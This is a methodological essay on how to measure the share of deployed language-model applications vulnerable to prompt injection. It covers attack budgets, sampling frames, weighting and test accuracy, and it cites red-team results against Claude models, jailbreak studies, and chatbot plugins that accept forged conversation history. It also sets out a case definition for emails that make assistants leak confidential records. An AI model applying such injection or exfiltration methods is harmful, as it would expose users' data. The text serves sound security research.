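Safeguards around a model can stop many attacks that mislead it from causing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's safety tests, describes a test of agents that use a web browser. Anthropic made ten attack attempts in each of 110 simulated environments. With the safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, in ten of the environments, but none succeeded with a setting called auto mode on. This setting combines a check for injected instructions in incoming text with a filter that blocks dangerous actions, so it can stop an attack even after the attack has misled the model.

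Anthropic ran the test in its product Claude Cowork, but notes that the version without safeguards does not exist in that product. The 2.64% figure measures how easily these attacks mislead the model without safeguards. A survey of deployed applications needs figures like the 0%, which applies to the version customers can use.

### The unit

The case definition has to specify what is being classified as vulnerable. If it is the model, the classification may depend on the environment the model works in. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

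The name of a model may not identify what produced the answer. Anthropic's system passes some requests to an older model when a filter detects content related to hacking. In one coding test of Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attackers succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but never on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A survey that recorded only the model's name would attribute another model's failures to Fable 5.1. Testing the whole application avoids this error because it includes the routing.

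The same application can be installed many times, so the share of installations that are vulnerable can differ from the share of applications that are. Suppose one vendor's chatbot runs on 400 shop websites and another 100 shops have each built their own. If only the vendor's chatbot is vulnerable, 80% of installations are vulnerable but only one of the 101 applications is. The share of installations is closer to what a shopper encounters, while the share of applications better reflects how many development teams have work to do.

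Installations of the same product can differ too. Claude Cowork always checks incoming text for injected instructions, but auto mode can be on or off, so two customers may have different protection. The definition should specify the settings, such as the defaults for new customers. Counting organisations instead of applications repeats the problem in Orca Security's figures, where a company with hundreds of flawed packages counts the same as a company with one.

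### The attacker, the outcome and the date

Whether an application is vulnerable depends partly on where an attacker can enter text. An application may resist a stranger who can only send an email but not an employee who can type into the assistant, or the reverse. The attacker's knowledge and skill matter too, so the number of attempts doesn't fully describe an attack. Anthropic used two versions of an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning on, the older version succeeded at least once in seven scenarios. The newer one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded at least once in 36.

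The definition must also specify a sensible outcome to count as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" would be precise but useless as a measure of safety. They found a less obvious mismatch in an earlier jailbreaking study, whose 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They also judged that, of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, only one would clearly do so if the model complied. A high success rate on such prompts partly measures how often a model answers harmless questions.

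A severity threshold can change the result as much as the choice of outcome. Anthropic reports that all the successful browser attacks were in low-severity scenarios, so a definition that required at least moderate severity would have counted none of the ten environments in which Fable 5.1 failed without safeguards. Evaluators should write down the threshold before testing starts, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose the one that makes the result look best.

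Finally, a case definition needs a date for the application and another for the attacks. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. In the September 2026 system card, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8% on an enlarged version of the benchmark. The rise doesn't show that the model got worse, because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun requiring external testers to run with its filters on. Products also change quickly. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was already reviewing the system card for Fable 5.1's successor.

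### The attempt budget

Suppose that each attempt on an application succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The formula for organisations with at least one flawed package then applies to attempts as well:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of breaching an application, the chance of at least one breach is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. How much the number of attempts affects a survey's results depends on how *p*, the chance of a breach per attempt, varies between applications. For example, a fleet of 100 applications might have 50 that are strong (*p* = 0.001), 30 that are middling (*p* = 0.02) and 20 that are weak (*p* = 0.3). The table shows how many of these an attacker should expect to breach with each number of attempts.

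| Applications | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 31.6 |
| 30 middling | 0.6 | 5.5 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| 20 weak | 6.0 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Expected share breached | 7% | 25% | 51% | 82% |

The applications are the same in every column. Four surveyors could accurately report that 7%, 25%, 51% and 82% of them are vulnerable, and a reader who didn't know the budgets might conclude that security was rapidly getting worse.

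Putting the average success rate into the formula does not correctly convert one column to another. The average *p* in the fleet is 6.65%, which would give 50% at ten attempts instead of the correct 25%. The formula overshoots because it treats every application as equally weak. Strong applications are less likely to break than the average suggests, and further attempts on a weak application that has already been broken add nothing to the count. Real results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Applying the formula to the 4.7% would predict 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Some of the model's test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

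Chouldechova and colleagues show how unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison between attacks. An earlier study reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 for two methods of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. For the first method, the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request under each of 49 settings, then chose the most promising of the 392. For the second, they sampled one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

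In a rerun of part of the experiment on 100 requests, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which can add up over 49 tries. A survey that tested each application only once would have missed this change.

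In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaking methods and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses per prompt at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The original comparison had reported 31% for one response to each unaltered prompt, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaking methods with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges (the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded), so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of an elaborate attack's apparent power may come from the number of tries. Survey reports should include the result of repeating a plain attack the same number of times.

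Some developers now publish results at several budgets, which makes them much easier to interpret. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. These are the probabilities that an attacker succeeds within the given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
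| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts. The benchmark's scenarios are not a sample of deployed products, so the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 does not mean that 1% of the applications built on it are vulnerable. The 1.0% also averages over different kinds of work, with rates at 15 attempts of 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use.

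A safeguard can look effective or ineffective depending on whether one counts successful attempts or compromised scenarios. With the newer coding attacker, Anthropic's check for injected instructions cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios with or without the check. The check would greatly help an owner who expects a few clumsy attacks, but it showed no benefit, when measured by scenarios, against an attacker that had 200 tries and had already trained on the same scenarios.

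The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones may not be. If an application always gives the same reply to the same text, a failed attack will fail again when repeated. An attacker who learns from each failure improves their chances, and an owner who notices the attempts can block the attacker. A surveyor can keep attempts independent by drawing each attack at random, with replacement, from a fixed collection and starting each attempt in a fresh session. Then *p* is the average success rate of the attacks in the collection against that application, and the formula is exact provided the application does not change.

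The surveyor also needs a rule for what counts as one attempt. Anthropic gives the example of a single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. Each installation faces one attempt if the unit is the installation, while the product faces a thousand if the unit is the product. For a strong product, where each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, the risk to each user is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one user suffers a breach is 63%.

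### From a probability to a yes or no

Measuring prevalence requires classifying every application as vulnerable or not, but an application whose responses vary randomly has only a probability of failing. If an application counts as vulnerable when at least one of the tester's ten attempts succeeds, the label depends on luck. In the fleet of 100, about five or six of the middling applications would fail such a test, and repeating it the next day would probably pick out different ones.

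A better definition sets a threshold for the probability itself. For example, an application could count as vulnerable if an attacker has at least a 50% chance of succeeding within the budget. Solving the formula for *p* gives the smallest success rate per attempt that makes an application a case:

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/k)

| Attempt budget | Smallest *p* that counts | Cases in the fleet | True prevalence |
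|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None | 0% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 20 weak | 20% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 20 weak, 30 middling | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | All | 100% |

These figures differ from the expected shares of 7%, 25%, 51% and 82% because they count applications above a threshold instead of adding up probabilities. Each application now has a status that does not change between test runs. A run of ten attempts is an imperfect test of that status. It wrongly flags a middling application 18% of the time and wrongly clears a weak one about 3% of the time.

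A survey of more serious harms might reasonably use a threshold lower than 50%. With a budget of ten attempts and a threshold of 10%, any application with *p* above about 1% would count as vulnerable, which would raise the fleet's prevalence from 20% to 50%. A survey can avoid the threshold by reporting the expected share of applications breached, provided it doesn't describe the result as a number of vulnerable applications.

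### Whether every application is vulnerable

A sceptic could object that all this is unnecessary because every language model application is vulnerable to a sufficiently capable attacker, so prevalence is trivially 100%. This objection has considerable support. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Alhajjar and colleagues expect many AI vulnerabilities to resist complete repair. Under the formula, any *p* above zero also brings the chance of success close to 100% if the attacker can keep trying. Even the strong applications in the fleet would have a 99% chance of being compromised after 5,000 attempts.

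Testing cannot prove the sceptic wrong either. None of the 1,100 browser attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded with auto mode on, but if every attempt had the same chance of success, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.27% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a thousand attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success.

However, the objection holds only if the definition leaves the attacker's budget and goal open. If the goal is fixed, such as forwarding the owner's files, some applications are safe from that attack, including any email assistant that cannot send anything. Fixing the budget then separates the remaining applications by how hard they are to breach. In the fleet, ten attempts are nearly always enough to breach the weak applications and almost never enough to breach the strong ones. An owner deciding what to repair first would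 want to know which applications are weak.

Small budgets are also often realistic. Anthropic describes its coding and computer-use tests as deliberately permissive, because they let the attacker train on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. But an assistant that reads thousands of strangers' emails a day gives attackers many easy attempts, so a survey of such assistants should use a large budget. A prevalence near 100% would then be a serious finding about those products rather than a trivial one. Researchers will also need to revise budgets as attackers become more skilled. Where the realistic budget is unknown, they can report prevalence at several budgets.

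### A complete case definition

In a survey of email assistants, which read a user's mail and can send messages for the user, an assistant counts as vulnerable if, on 1 March 2027, a stranger who can only send it email has at least a 50% chance of making it leak a confidential record within ten attempts. The surveyors run the tests in their own mailboxes, which contain invented records.

| Element | Rule |
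|---|---|
| Unit | One email assistant product, with the settings and safeguards that a new customer receives. A product with many customers counts once. |
| Type of flaw | Prompt injection. Flaws that an attacker can exploit without the model taking part do not count. |
| Attacker's access | The attacker can send email to the mailbox. They have no account, do not know the developer's prompt and cannot see the assistant's replies to its owner. |
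| Attacks | Each attempt uses one message drawn at random, with replacement, from a collection that the surveyors closed on 1 February 2027. |
| Attempt budget | Ten messages to one mailbox. The surveyors restore the mailbox and start a new session before each message. |
| Outcome | The assistant sends information from the mailbox to an address outside the owner's organisation, and the owner has neither requested nor approved this. A misleading summary does not count, nor does an attempt that a safeguard blocks. |
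| Severity threshold | The information includes at least one complete record marked confidential. |
| Decision rule | The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 50% or more, which is the same as a success rate of at least 6.7% per attempt. |
| Date | The version on offer to new customers on 1 March 2027. Later repairs do not change its status. |

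## Choosing the population and drawing a sample

The survey of email assistants needs a list of them, but nobody keeps a complete list of these or any other deployed language model applications. Surveyors instead draw the applications they test from a list or procedure called a sampling frame. An application missing from the frame cannot be selected, so the results extend to the wider population only if the missing applications resemble those in the frame.

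### What each list leaves out

Internet scans produce some of the longest lists. A scanner contacts every public internet address and records those whose responses are typical of a particular piece of software. Search engines such as FOFA index these responses. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) used FOFA to identify 320,102 public services built with 15 tools for running language models. One search term was "FastAPI", the name of a general-purpose web service toolkit, so the researchers also checked landing pages and other details to confirm the matches.

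An index can also include addresses that no longer respond. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. They found 152,137 addresses over the year but an average of 13,254 per day, so the year's list is more than eleven times as long as an average day's.

The year's list also has a larger share of short-lived addresses than a single day's list. Of the addresses in the year's list, 26.4%, or about 40,000, appeared on only one day. Over 362 days of scanning, that averages about 110 a day, less than 1% of a typical day's list. If short-lived servers are mostly careless experiments, a survey based on the year's list will give a higher prevalence estimate than one based on a single day.

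The servers that a scan can reach are unusual too. A standard installation of Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The scan finds servers whose owners changed that setting, or chose an installation method that opens the program to the network, and put no firewall in front. It misses owners who kept the default, so it over-represents the carelessness that a security survey is meant to measure.

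Researchers can draw a sample from app stores, which list products rather than addresses. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, selected 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They tried to make each application reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer, and succeeded with between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform. On two of the platforms, most applications consist largely of a system prompt, so the results may not apply to a bank's chatbot or an email assistant with access to files.

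A company's inventory of its applications can be an excellent sampling frame for that company, which may be able to test every application listed. The inventory will omit tools that staff adopted without telling anyone, and it is a poor guide to applications deployed elsewhere.

| Frame | What it leaves out | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Internet scan or index | Applications behind a firewall, and those built with software the scanner does not recognise | Dead servers, and one server listed under several addresses |
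| App store | Applications that companies offer only on their own websites or to their own staff | Abandoned products |
| Website crawl | Applications without a public web page, and chatbots that leave no recognisable mark in a page's code | Sites whose chatbot is broken or switched off |
| Company inventory | Unapproved tools, and every other company | Retired projects |
| Security firm's clients | Applications whose owners never commission a test | The same application tested twice |

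Combining several lists covers more applications but creates duplicates. An application that appears on two lists has about twice the chance of selection, so the surveyor has to remove the second entry or account for the duplication in the analysis.

### Exposed services and published flaws

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, reported that 28,870 of 63,243 public language model services (45.6%) had at least one remotely exploitable flaw. They started from 529 published flaws in 77 open-source projects and kept the 233 that were remotely exploitable, which affected 21 projects. A FOFA search for those projects gave 353,211 addresses, of which 63,243 responded. Wang and colleagues counted a service as having a flaw if it ran a software version that the flaw affects.

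Three products account for 91.6% of the matches: Open WebUI, which provides a chat page, Dify, which people use to build applications, and Ollama.

| Product | Services that responded | Services matched to a flaw | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Dify | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| The other 18 products | 23,190 | 2,430 | 10% |
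| All 21 products | 63,243 | 28,870 | 46% |

The 45.6% depends heavily on this mix. The share is 66% among the three large products, and that would be the overall figure if nobody used the other 18.

The choice of projects also raises the figure. Wang and colleagues searched only for software already known to have remotely exploitable flaws, so the denominator excludes services built with any of the other 56 projects. If the search had included another 63,243 reachable services running software without such a flaw, the share would have halved to 22.8%.

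Most of the indexed addresses, 289,968 of them, did not respond. The share of all indexed addresses with a flaw would be 8% if none of these had one and 90% if all of them did. The true uncertainty is probably much smaller, because many of the unresponsive addresses no longer host anything and do not belong in the population. For Ollama, FOFA listed 100,706 addresses and 8,103 responded, while the daily scans by Xu and colleagues never found more than 16,821. But firewalls may have blocked the researchers from reaching some services, and leaving out well-protected services makes less protected ones look typical.

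A version match is also weaker evidence than a demonstrated exploit. The owner may have repaired the flaw without changing the version number, or switched off the feature that contains it. Matching cannot detect unpublished flaws. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may produce both false positives and false negatives. The 45.6% is therefore an apparent prevalence, from a test whose sensitivity and specificity are unknown.

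Like Orca Security's figure for AI packages, this one has little to do with prompt injection. Only 24 of the 529 flaws arose because software trusted a model's output without checking it. The 45.6% figure covers only services that ran one of 21 products with known remote flaws, appeared in FOFA and responded. It is the share of those services running a version with at least one of the flaws.

### Chatbots on public websites

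In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) built their frame from a web crawl. They chose 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website, then searched for traces of them in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages covering 38.3 million domains. This gave 10,417 websites. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not require a plugin to have a known flaw.

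Their exclusions still limit the population. They left out enterprise services such as Zendesk, partly because they considered these less prone to the risks they were studying. They also left out WordPress plugins that had fewer than 50 installations or that they could not run in their laboratory, and three products, used by about 300 sites, that had no free or short-term version. The results therefore mostly describe chatbots on the websites of small organisations.

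A trace of a chatbot in a page's code doesn't guarantee that the chatbot works. When the researchers visited 200 randomly selected sites, 195 were online, 180 still had the trace, 162 displayed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. Counting the other 75 as secure would understate prevalence among working chatbots by more than a third.

In eight of the 17 plugins, the visitor's browser sends the earlier conversation back with each new message, and the plugin does not check that this history is genuine. An attacker can insert fake messages that the model treats as its own or, with most of these plugins, as the developer's. These eight are 47% of the plugins, but about 8,000 sites used them, or 77% of the sites in the frame.

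One company can quickly change the share of affected sites. The most popular plugin was on about 4,000 sites, and its maker's servers handle the conversations for all of them. After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw, the company moved the conversation records to its own servers by December 2024. Based on the August site counts, this fix reduced the share of affected sites from 77% to about 38%, while the share of affected plugins fell only from 47% to 41%.

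Kaya and colleagues also drew a random sample of 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin, which can copy text from a shop's pages into the chatbot's context. At 13 of the shops (13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21%), the chatbot repeated details from customer reviews, so text written by strangers had reached the model. The sample covers only shops with this plugin, although the paper's summary applies the 13% to e-commerce websites generally. The researchers also didn't plant instructions in the reviews to see whether the model would follow them, so the figure measures exposure rather than successful attacks.

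### Small sets chosen by hand

Many studies test a few dozen applications that the researchers picked themselves. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested 36 applications that used a language model and had no waiting list, most of them from an online directory of AI tools. They counted an application as vulnerable if any of five kinds of attack worked at least once, and 31 of the 36 (86%) were vulnerable by that definition. Ten vendors confirmed the flaw.

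Liu and colleagues did not choose the 36 applications at random. If they had, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 94%, but that interval accounts only for chance in random sampling. Three of the five applications that resisted used specialised models rather than general-purpose ones, so a directory with more such products could have given a much lower figure. The result also dates from 2023, and developers have changed both models and safeguards a great deal since then.

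The same researchers had used ten of the 36 applications in a pilot study that helped them design the attack. This could have inflated the result, since the attack might have suited those ten better than the others. It apparently did not, because the attack worked on eight of the ten and on 23 of the other 26.

A 2026 paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics used a similar number of applications, 37. Even with a random sample of that size, a measured prevalence of 50% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Small sets are better suited to showing that an attack works on real products, since researchers can examine each product closely and discuss the results with its vendor.

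### When vulnerable applications are more likely to be tested

Selection bias arises when an application's chance of being in the sample depends on whether it is vulnerable. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applications are vulnerable and that a security firm assesses 30% of the vulnerable ones but only 10% of the rest. It assesses 90 vulnerable applications and 70 sound ones, so 56% of the assessed applications are vulnerable, although the true prevalence is 30%. The general formula is:

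share of assessed applications that are vulnerable = rπ / (rπ + 1 − π)

Here π is the true prevalence, and *r* is how many times as likely a vulnerable application is to be assessed as a sound one. For a true prevalence of 30%:

| How likely a vulnerable application is to be assessed, compared with a sound one | Share of assessed applications that are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| One third as likely | 12.5% |
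| Equally likely | 30% |
| Three times as likely | 56% |
| Ten times as likely | 81% |

The bias can run in either direction. Owners may commission a test because they already suspect a problem, which makes *r* greater than 1. But owners who take security seriously may also be more likely to pay for tests, which could make *r* less than 1. A larger sample does not remove the bias, because assessing ten times as many applications at the same unequal rates gives the same 56% with a narrower confidence interval.

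The formula can also be used to calculate the true prevalence from the rate found in audits. If the widely repeated 73% came from audits in which vulnerable deployments were three times as likely to be assessed as secure ones, the true prevalence was 47%. If they were a third as likely, it was 89%. A firm could estimate *r* for its own clients by testing a small random sample of applications whose owners had never commissioned an assessment.

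### Random samples, strata and weights

In a simple random sample, every application in the frame has the same chance of selection. The surveyor removes duplicates, numbers the remaining entries and uses a computer to select from them at random. Random selection keeps the surveyor's preferences out of the sample and makes the usual confidence intervals valid for the frame.

Stratified sampling divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each so that each has enough cases for a separate estimate. The overall estimate needs weights, because the groups' shares of the sample may differ from their shares of the population. An application's weight is 1 divided by its probability of selection, which is the number of applications in the frame that it represents.

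The 200 websites that Kaya and colleagues visited show how weights work, although the researchers did not stratify that sample. It contained proportionally more sites with WordPress plugins than the frame did:

| Type of plugin | Sites in the frame | Sites visited | Working chatbots | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress | 3,534 | 84 | 39 | 46% |
| Generic | 6,883 | 116 | 86 | 74% |
| Total | 10,417 | 200 | 125 | 62.5% |

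Each visited WordPress site represents about 42 sites in the frame, and each generic one about 59. The weighted estimate is 42 × 39 + 59 × 86, or about 6,700 working chatbots. That is 65% of the frame, compared with 62.5% unweighted. The correction is small because the sample's mix of WordPress and generic sites was close to the frame's.

Weighting matters more when researchers take the same number of applications from groups of very different sizes. Yang and colleagues took 200 applications from every platform. If one platform hosted 200,000 applications and another 2,000, each tested application would represent 1,000 applications on the first and ten on the second. Pooling all six platforms gives 1,064 leaks in 1,200 applications, or 89%, but this treats the platforms as equally large. Weighting by size could give a figure from 81% to 93.5%. Outsiders cannot calculate the weighted figure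 because Yang and colleagues replaced the platforms' names with letters in their results.

Weights can correct only for differences that the surveyor knows about. If popular applications are over-represented within each platform, weighting by platform leaves that bias in place. Weights also cannot account for applications that had no chance of selection.

### Refusals and dead ends

Some owners will refuse to let a stranger test their application. Suppose a surveyor draws 500 applications at random, 200 owners agree, and 30 of those applications are vulnerable. The prevalence among the tested applications is 15%, but the prevalence in the full sample could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 300 are vulnerable, to 66%, if all of them are.

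When owners refuse, it is better to record what is known about them, such as the size of the company and the type of product, than to replace each one with the next willing owner. Replacement would bring the sample back to 500, but the sample would still contain only willing owners. If the records show that large companies refuse more often, the surveyor can give more weight to the large companies that agreed. Weighting works only if, among companies of the same size, those that agree are about as likely to be vulnerable as those that refuse.

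The surveyor also has to distinguish refusals from entries that don't belong in the frame. A website that has removed its chatbot is outside a population of working chatbots, so the surveyor can drop it without bias. Chatbots that may be down only temporarily are harder to classify. Of the 37 visible chatbots that failed to answer Kaya and colleagues, 13 had run out of prepaid credit with OpenAI and might have worked again the following week. A rule set in advance, such as visiting each site on three different days, prevents the surveyor from deciding these cases after seeing the results.

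Researchers can sometimes test applications without asking for permission if they use only harmless tests. When Kaya and colleagues tried to extract system prompts from chatbots on 300 randomly selected websites, they put their contact details in each request and gave owners a way to opt out. Fewer owners may well refuse this way than if they were invited by email, but the survey can measure less, because an outsider cannot safely test whether an assistant will leak somebody's files.

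### Installations and users

A random sample of applications does not represent their users. Suppose that ten chatbots have 100,000 users each and 990 have 1,000 each, and that one of the large chatbots and 297 of the small ones are vulnerable. About 30% of the chatbots are vulnerable, but only about 20% of users use a vulnerable one (counting a person who uses two chatbots as two users).

Popular applications may differ from the rest. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, one WordPress plugin's chatbot worked on 53% of sites overall but on 74% of those among the 100,000 most visited websites. Popular sites might also be better at keeping attackers out, or they might give their chatbots more tools, which would create more ways to cause harm.

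A simple random sample of 100 of the 1,000 chatbots would include only about one of the ten large ones, so the estimated share of users affected would depend heavily on which one was drawn. Selecting chatbots with probability proportional to their number of users is a better way to estimate that share. If the surveyor draws them one at a time and returns each to the pool, the unweighted share of draws that land on a vulnerable chatbot estimates the share of users affected. This method requires user numbers for every chatbot in the frame, and for many products only the vendor has them.

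Content platforms already measure prevalence this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates the share of views, rather than of posts, that go to content breaking the company's rules, so a post that nobody sees doesn't affect the estimate.

### Applications that share a component

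Four hundred websites that use the same 17 plugins may provide much less information than 400 unrelated ones. If a plugin has a flaw, many of its sites are vulnerable together, so after testing a few of them the surveyor can often guess the rest. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of tested sites per plugin, and ρ (rho) is the correlation in vulnerability between two sites with the same plugin. A ρ of 0 means that sharing a plugin makes no difference, and a ρ of 1 means that the sites with a given plugin are either all vulnerable or all not vulnerable. Dividing the number of tested sites by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent sites that would give an equally precise estimate.

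With 400 sites spread evenly over 17 plugins, *m* is about 23.5. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 7.8, so the 400 sites carry about as much information as 52 independent ones. For a measured prevalence of 20%, the margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points to 11.

Testing more sites for each plugin hardly helps, but adding plugins does:

| Sites tested | Plugins | Design effect (ρ = 0.3) | Effective sample size |
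|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 17 | 7.8 | 52 |
| 4,000 | 17 | 71 | 56 |
| 400 | 100 | 1.9 | 211 |

Even an effective sample size of 52 is optimistic, because real plugins differ greatly in how many sites they serve. In the August 2024 data, the two largest served more than 60% of the sites. If the 400 tested sites followed the same distribution, the average site would share its plugin with about 89 others in the sample. The design effect would then be about 28, and the effective sample size only 14.

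A sample of 400 sites that use 17 plugins estimates the share of vulnerable sites less precisely than 400 independent sites would when the plugins stand in for a larger group, such as all website chatbots or next year's plugins. No precision is lost if the population is only the sites that use these 17 and the surveyor draws sites from it at random, because there are no other plugins to be uncertain about. A surveyor who wants to generalise to a larger group should therefore sample plugins first and then a few sites for each.

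Shared models can have the same effect as shared plugins. If most of the applications in a survey use one company's model, an update to that model could change many results at once. Researchers should record the plugin, model and hosting service for each application so they can estimate ρ from their own data.

### Looking for rare flaws

Simple random sampling is inefficient when few applications are vulnerable. At a prevalence of 1%, 500 tests will find about five cases. Surveyors can find more by sampling likely cases at a higher rate, but to estimate prevalence they need to know each application's chance of selection and correct for it.

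Dobi and colleagues use a machine learning model that scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. In the basic version of their method, a post's chance of selection is proportional to:

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every post with any views some chance of selection, even if the model scores it close to zero. The score affects only which posts the system selects. A separate model then labels each selected post as breaking the rule or not, and the system divides each result by the post's probability of selection. An inaccurate score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In three policy areas, the method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labelled posts.

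For applications, the score could come from a quick automated check of whether a product reads outside text and can take actions. Suppose this check marks 10,000 of 100,000 applications as high-risk, and 800 of those are vulnerable, compared with 200 of the other 90,000. The true prevalence is then 1%. The table compares four ways of using 500 tests. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true prevalence.

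| High-risk tests | Low-risk tests | Vulnerable applications found, on average | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (about the same as simple random sampling) | 450 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 300 | 17 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 200 | 24 | 0.34 |
| 450 | 50 | 36 | 0.61 |

In a sample of 300 high-risk applications and 200 low-risk ones, about 4.9% would be vulnerable, nearly five times the true prevalence. Weighting corrects this error. Each tested high-risk application represents about 33 in the population and each tested low-risk one represents 450, so the weighted total is, on average, the true 1,000 vulnerable applications.

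The design that finds the most cases is also the least precise. The surveyor tests 450 high-risk applications and only 50 low-risk ones, so each low-risk application tested represents 1,800. Usually none of the 50 is vulnerable, and the estimate is about 0.8%. If one is vulnerable, the estimate rises by 1.8 percentage points. If the surveyor tested no low-risk applications, the estimate would miss the 200 vulnerable ones among them, and no weighting could correct for that.

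Dobi and colleagues note that confidence intervals are still wide when violations are rare, and that a few heavily weighted posts can move a day's estimate. They can label more posts, and a typical policy area already uses between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day. But a team that attacks applications by hand may only be able to test a few hundred in a whole survey.

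## Measuring how often the test is right

Once the surveyors have drawn a sample of email assistants, they need a test and an estimate of its sensitivity and specificity. Both depend on the whole procedure: the attacks, the number of tries, the judge, and the tester (the person or program that carries out the attacks). A vendor's statement that its judge is 95% accurate covers only one of these parts. If the attacks are too weak to fool any assistant, the test will miss every vulnerable product even with a perfect judge.

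### Where the errors come from

The case definition for the email assistants draws attacks from a large collection of messages. Suppose the surveyors can afford only a scanner that uses 20 of these messages, and they run it on 100 assistants that are vulnerable under the definition:

| Part of the test | What goes wrong | Vulnerable assistants the test can still flag |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Breaks off early on 10 assistants, for example because a connection fails | 90 |
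| Attacks | None of the 20 messages works on another 18 | 72 |
| Number of tries | All ten tries happen to fail on another 11 | 61 |
| Judge | Overlooks the leak in another 6 | 55 |

The scanner's sensitivity is 55%, even though each part of the test misses at most a fifth of the vulnerable assistants that reach it. A perfect judge would raise sensitivity to only 61%, and attacks that could fool every vulnerable assistant would raise it to about 69%.

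A secure assistant can also fail the test. The judge might count a harmless message as a successful attack if it quotes the attacker's request or contains a "confidential record" that the model made up. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that commonly used judges count some made-up answers as successes, and they mention a judge that flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text.

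The tester can also cause false alarms. If the scanner connects through a developer interface without the filter that new customers receive, it may report a leak that the filter would have stopped. Other false alarms happen by chance, because an assistant whose leak rate is below the definition's threshold can still leak once in ten tries.

### How much the tester matters

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models each attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. The server ran three services, each with an ordinary security flaw, so a perfect tester would have exploited all three every time.

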